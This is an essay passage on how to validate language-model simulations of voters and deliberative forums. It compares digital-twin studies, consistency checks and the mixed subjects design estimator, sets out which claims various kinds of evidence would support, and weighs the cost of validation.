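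### What a large preregistered test looks like

Peng and colleagues' study is a good model for the size and openness of such a test. They created "digital twins", each a persona based on one American's answers to more than 500 questions. The 1,784 people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the response scale.

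| | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Persona with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The other rows show that hundreds of answers about a person added almost nothing to accuracy beyond 14 demographic facts, although they did help somewhat in telling people apart. Without those rows, an accuracy of 0.748 would look respectable.

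The new studies also revealed probable leakage of published findings into the model's training data. The twins showed a strong default effect (people's tendency to keep whatever option is preselected) in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Most results come from GPT-4.1, now an old model, but other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave broadly similar results.

Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), advises political campaigns on using simulated focus groups. He says they should consider what the group is for, how risky the decision is, and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. The first two criteria are sensible. The third ranks digital twins as the closest imitation, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a detailed persona does not guarantee accuracy, so a campaign would need test results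 to apply this criterion.

Bang and colleagues' study is more recent and uses much stronger models. After developing their method, they froze it and ran it once on two later poll reports, and their main findings held. The best model was worth 33 people, and all 11 models combined were worth 34.

On an earlier set of 250 questions, from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model was as accurate as a random sample of 49 people. For a share near 59%, its typical error would be about 7 points, so even this model would usually fail the equivalence test above. Neither study included discussion, so both tested only static fidelity. Predicting how a forum changes opinions could be harder or easier. An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which GPT-4 and similar models often forecast the results of social science experiments well.

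### How existing proposals compare

Wali and Tayyab propose the only one of these procedures designed specifically for simulated changes of opinion. It has four steps:

1. Run a small deliberative poll on the subject of interest.
2. Give matching personas the same briefing.
3. Reject a model that moves in the wrong direction on questions about group identity, and scale down the shifts of one that moves too far.
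4. Check whether the model does well on policy questions but badly on questions about opponents.

The last step is valuable because an overall average could hide that pattern. The scaling is risky because a small poll measures small shifts poorly. In their uncorrected figures, Gemini's average shift in hostility was 1.36 points, and the human shift was probably between 0.09 and 0.33. The correct divisor could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 15. The procedure also doesn't require sealed predictions or a comparison with simple baselines, and their test used a 2019 poll that the models may have seen in training.

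Neumann and colleagues offer much cheaper checks that a builder can run before collecting much human data. One is logical consistency. If a model simulates men's and women's opinions and also an average opinion, the average should lie between the other two. Another check is whether the differences between groups match what people who know the subject expect. In the version published in 2026, Neumann and colleagues tested nine models, and none passed in full.

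These checks are good for eliminating weak simulators early, but passing them doesn't show that a simulator matches people. Checking against experts' expectations could also reward a model for repeating stereotypes the experts share.

Larooij and Törnberg are less optimistic about a standard procedure. They point out that researchers have proposed shared frameworks for agent simulations for years, but these were either rarely reused or too loose to standardize anything. A later version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reports that studies often use measures only loosely tied to the mechanisms under study. A protocol for deliberative forums might do better because the forums already share a format, with the same survey before and after.

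The remaining approach doesn't try to show that a model can replace people. In *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), human answers are the gold standard, and model predictions serve only to make the estimate more precise. One version of the method, which Hullman and colleagues describe, estimates an average as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{large}}\right)$$

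$\bar{Y}$ is the average answer of the people surveyed, $\bar{f}_{\text{people}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and $\bar{f}_{\text{large}}$ is its average prediction for a much larger sample. The weight $\lambda$ is higher when the model predicts individuals' answers well.

For example, suppose 58% of 100 people support a proposal. The model predicts 65% for those 100 people and 67% for 10,000 others from the same population. Its prediction for the 100 people is 7 points too high, but the two predictions suggest that they are slightly less supportive than the population. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate of the population's support is 58 − (65 − 67), or 60%.

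The method avoids bias even when the model is poor, but so far it has gained little. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another study, with 100 human answers, gained up to 14%. The method assumes that human answers are independent of each other, but people in a discussion group influence each other's answers, so it would need adapting for a forum.

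### Which claims the evidence would support

Jang and colleagues argue that finding arguments and simulating a public are separate uses that need different validation. Over a debate, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides, even though their opinions did not match the population's. The table extends this distinction to more ambitious claims.

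| Evidence | Claim it would support | Claim it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agents' arguments and find them accurate, relevant and sometimes new | The simulation is useful for finding arguments | Any estimate of how many people would accept them |
| Sealed predictions beat every baseline on 20 or more recent forums of one kind | It can forecast a similar forum, with a known typical error | Forecasts for very different topics or populations |
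| The typical error is also within an agreed margin, individual paths match, and the controls show that agents respond to discussion | It can replace a forum as a source of information | The forum's democratic authority or its benefits to participants |
| The error also stays small as forums get longer, and the simulator passes the indirect long-run tests | Its conclusions are a reasonable hypothesis about idealized reflection | A claim to speak for what people would conclude |

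Transcripts that read well do not satisfy any of the last three rows. In Jang and colleagues' study, agents arguing alone scored at least as high as debating agents on justification, respect and concern for the common good. Meeting Flechtner's three conditions for deliberation would not satisfy those rows either, because a group can deliberate well and still reach a different conclusion from the people it represents.

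Replacing a forum with a simulation requires more evidence than forecasting the forum's result, because organizers would no longer have a real result to correct the simulation's mistakes. The evidence in the row on idealized reflection supports only a hypothesis, so acting on it would require further reasons that real people could examine.

### Does validation cost as much as the forums it would replace?

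Neumann and colleagues warn that the human data needed to validate simulated opinions can cost as much as an ordinary survey. Hullman and colleagues similarly worry that researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a model might be just as happy using that data alone. This objection is right for a single decision, because a city that has to hold a forum to check its simulation should simply use the forum's result.

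The objection that validation costs too much is much weaker when the forums will take place anyway. Registering predictions for the next 20 deliberative polls would require computing time, staff and better record-keeping, but no extra forums. If the validators had to pay for 20 new forums, the simulator would have to replace more than 20 later ones before it saved any money. Developers might well release a new model before then, which would mean repeating at least part of the testing.

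Builders can also save money by matching the test to the claim. To check a list of arguments, they need only some knowledgeable readers and a few recordings of real discussions. They can use the cheap consistency checks to reject bad simulators before involving any participants. The later stages need varying amounts of human data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal threshold for panels of simulated consumers, because the amount depends on factors such as the response rate, how much people's answers vary and which subgroup matters.

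Using a simulator to make real forums smaller would currently save little. By Bang and colleagues' formula, combining 500 real respondents with a simulator equivalent to 49 more gives the precision of 549 people, which narrows the margin of error by less than 5%.

### Who is doing this now?

Parts of such a regime already exist. Peng and colleagues released their data and code as a public testbed for digital twins. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for experiments that combine human answers with model predictions. But neither project covers deliberation, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that validation methodology for social simulations with language-model agents "remains nascent".

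It is unclear whether any organization is running or planning the full protocol for deliberative forums. An organizer of deliberative polls could start at little expense. A few weeks before each event, it could publish the briefing and the first survey's results and invite anyone to submit a sealed forecast, whether from a simulator, a formula or their own judgment.
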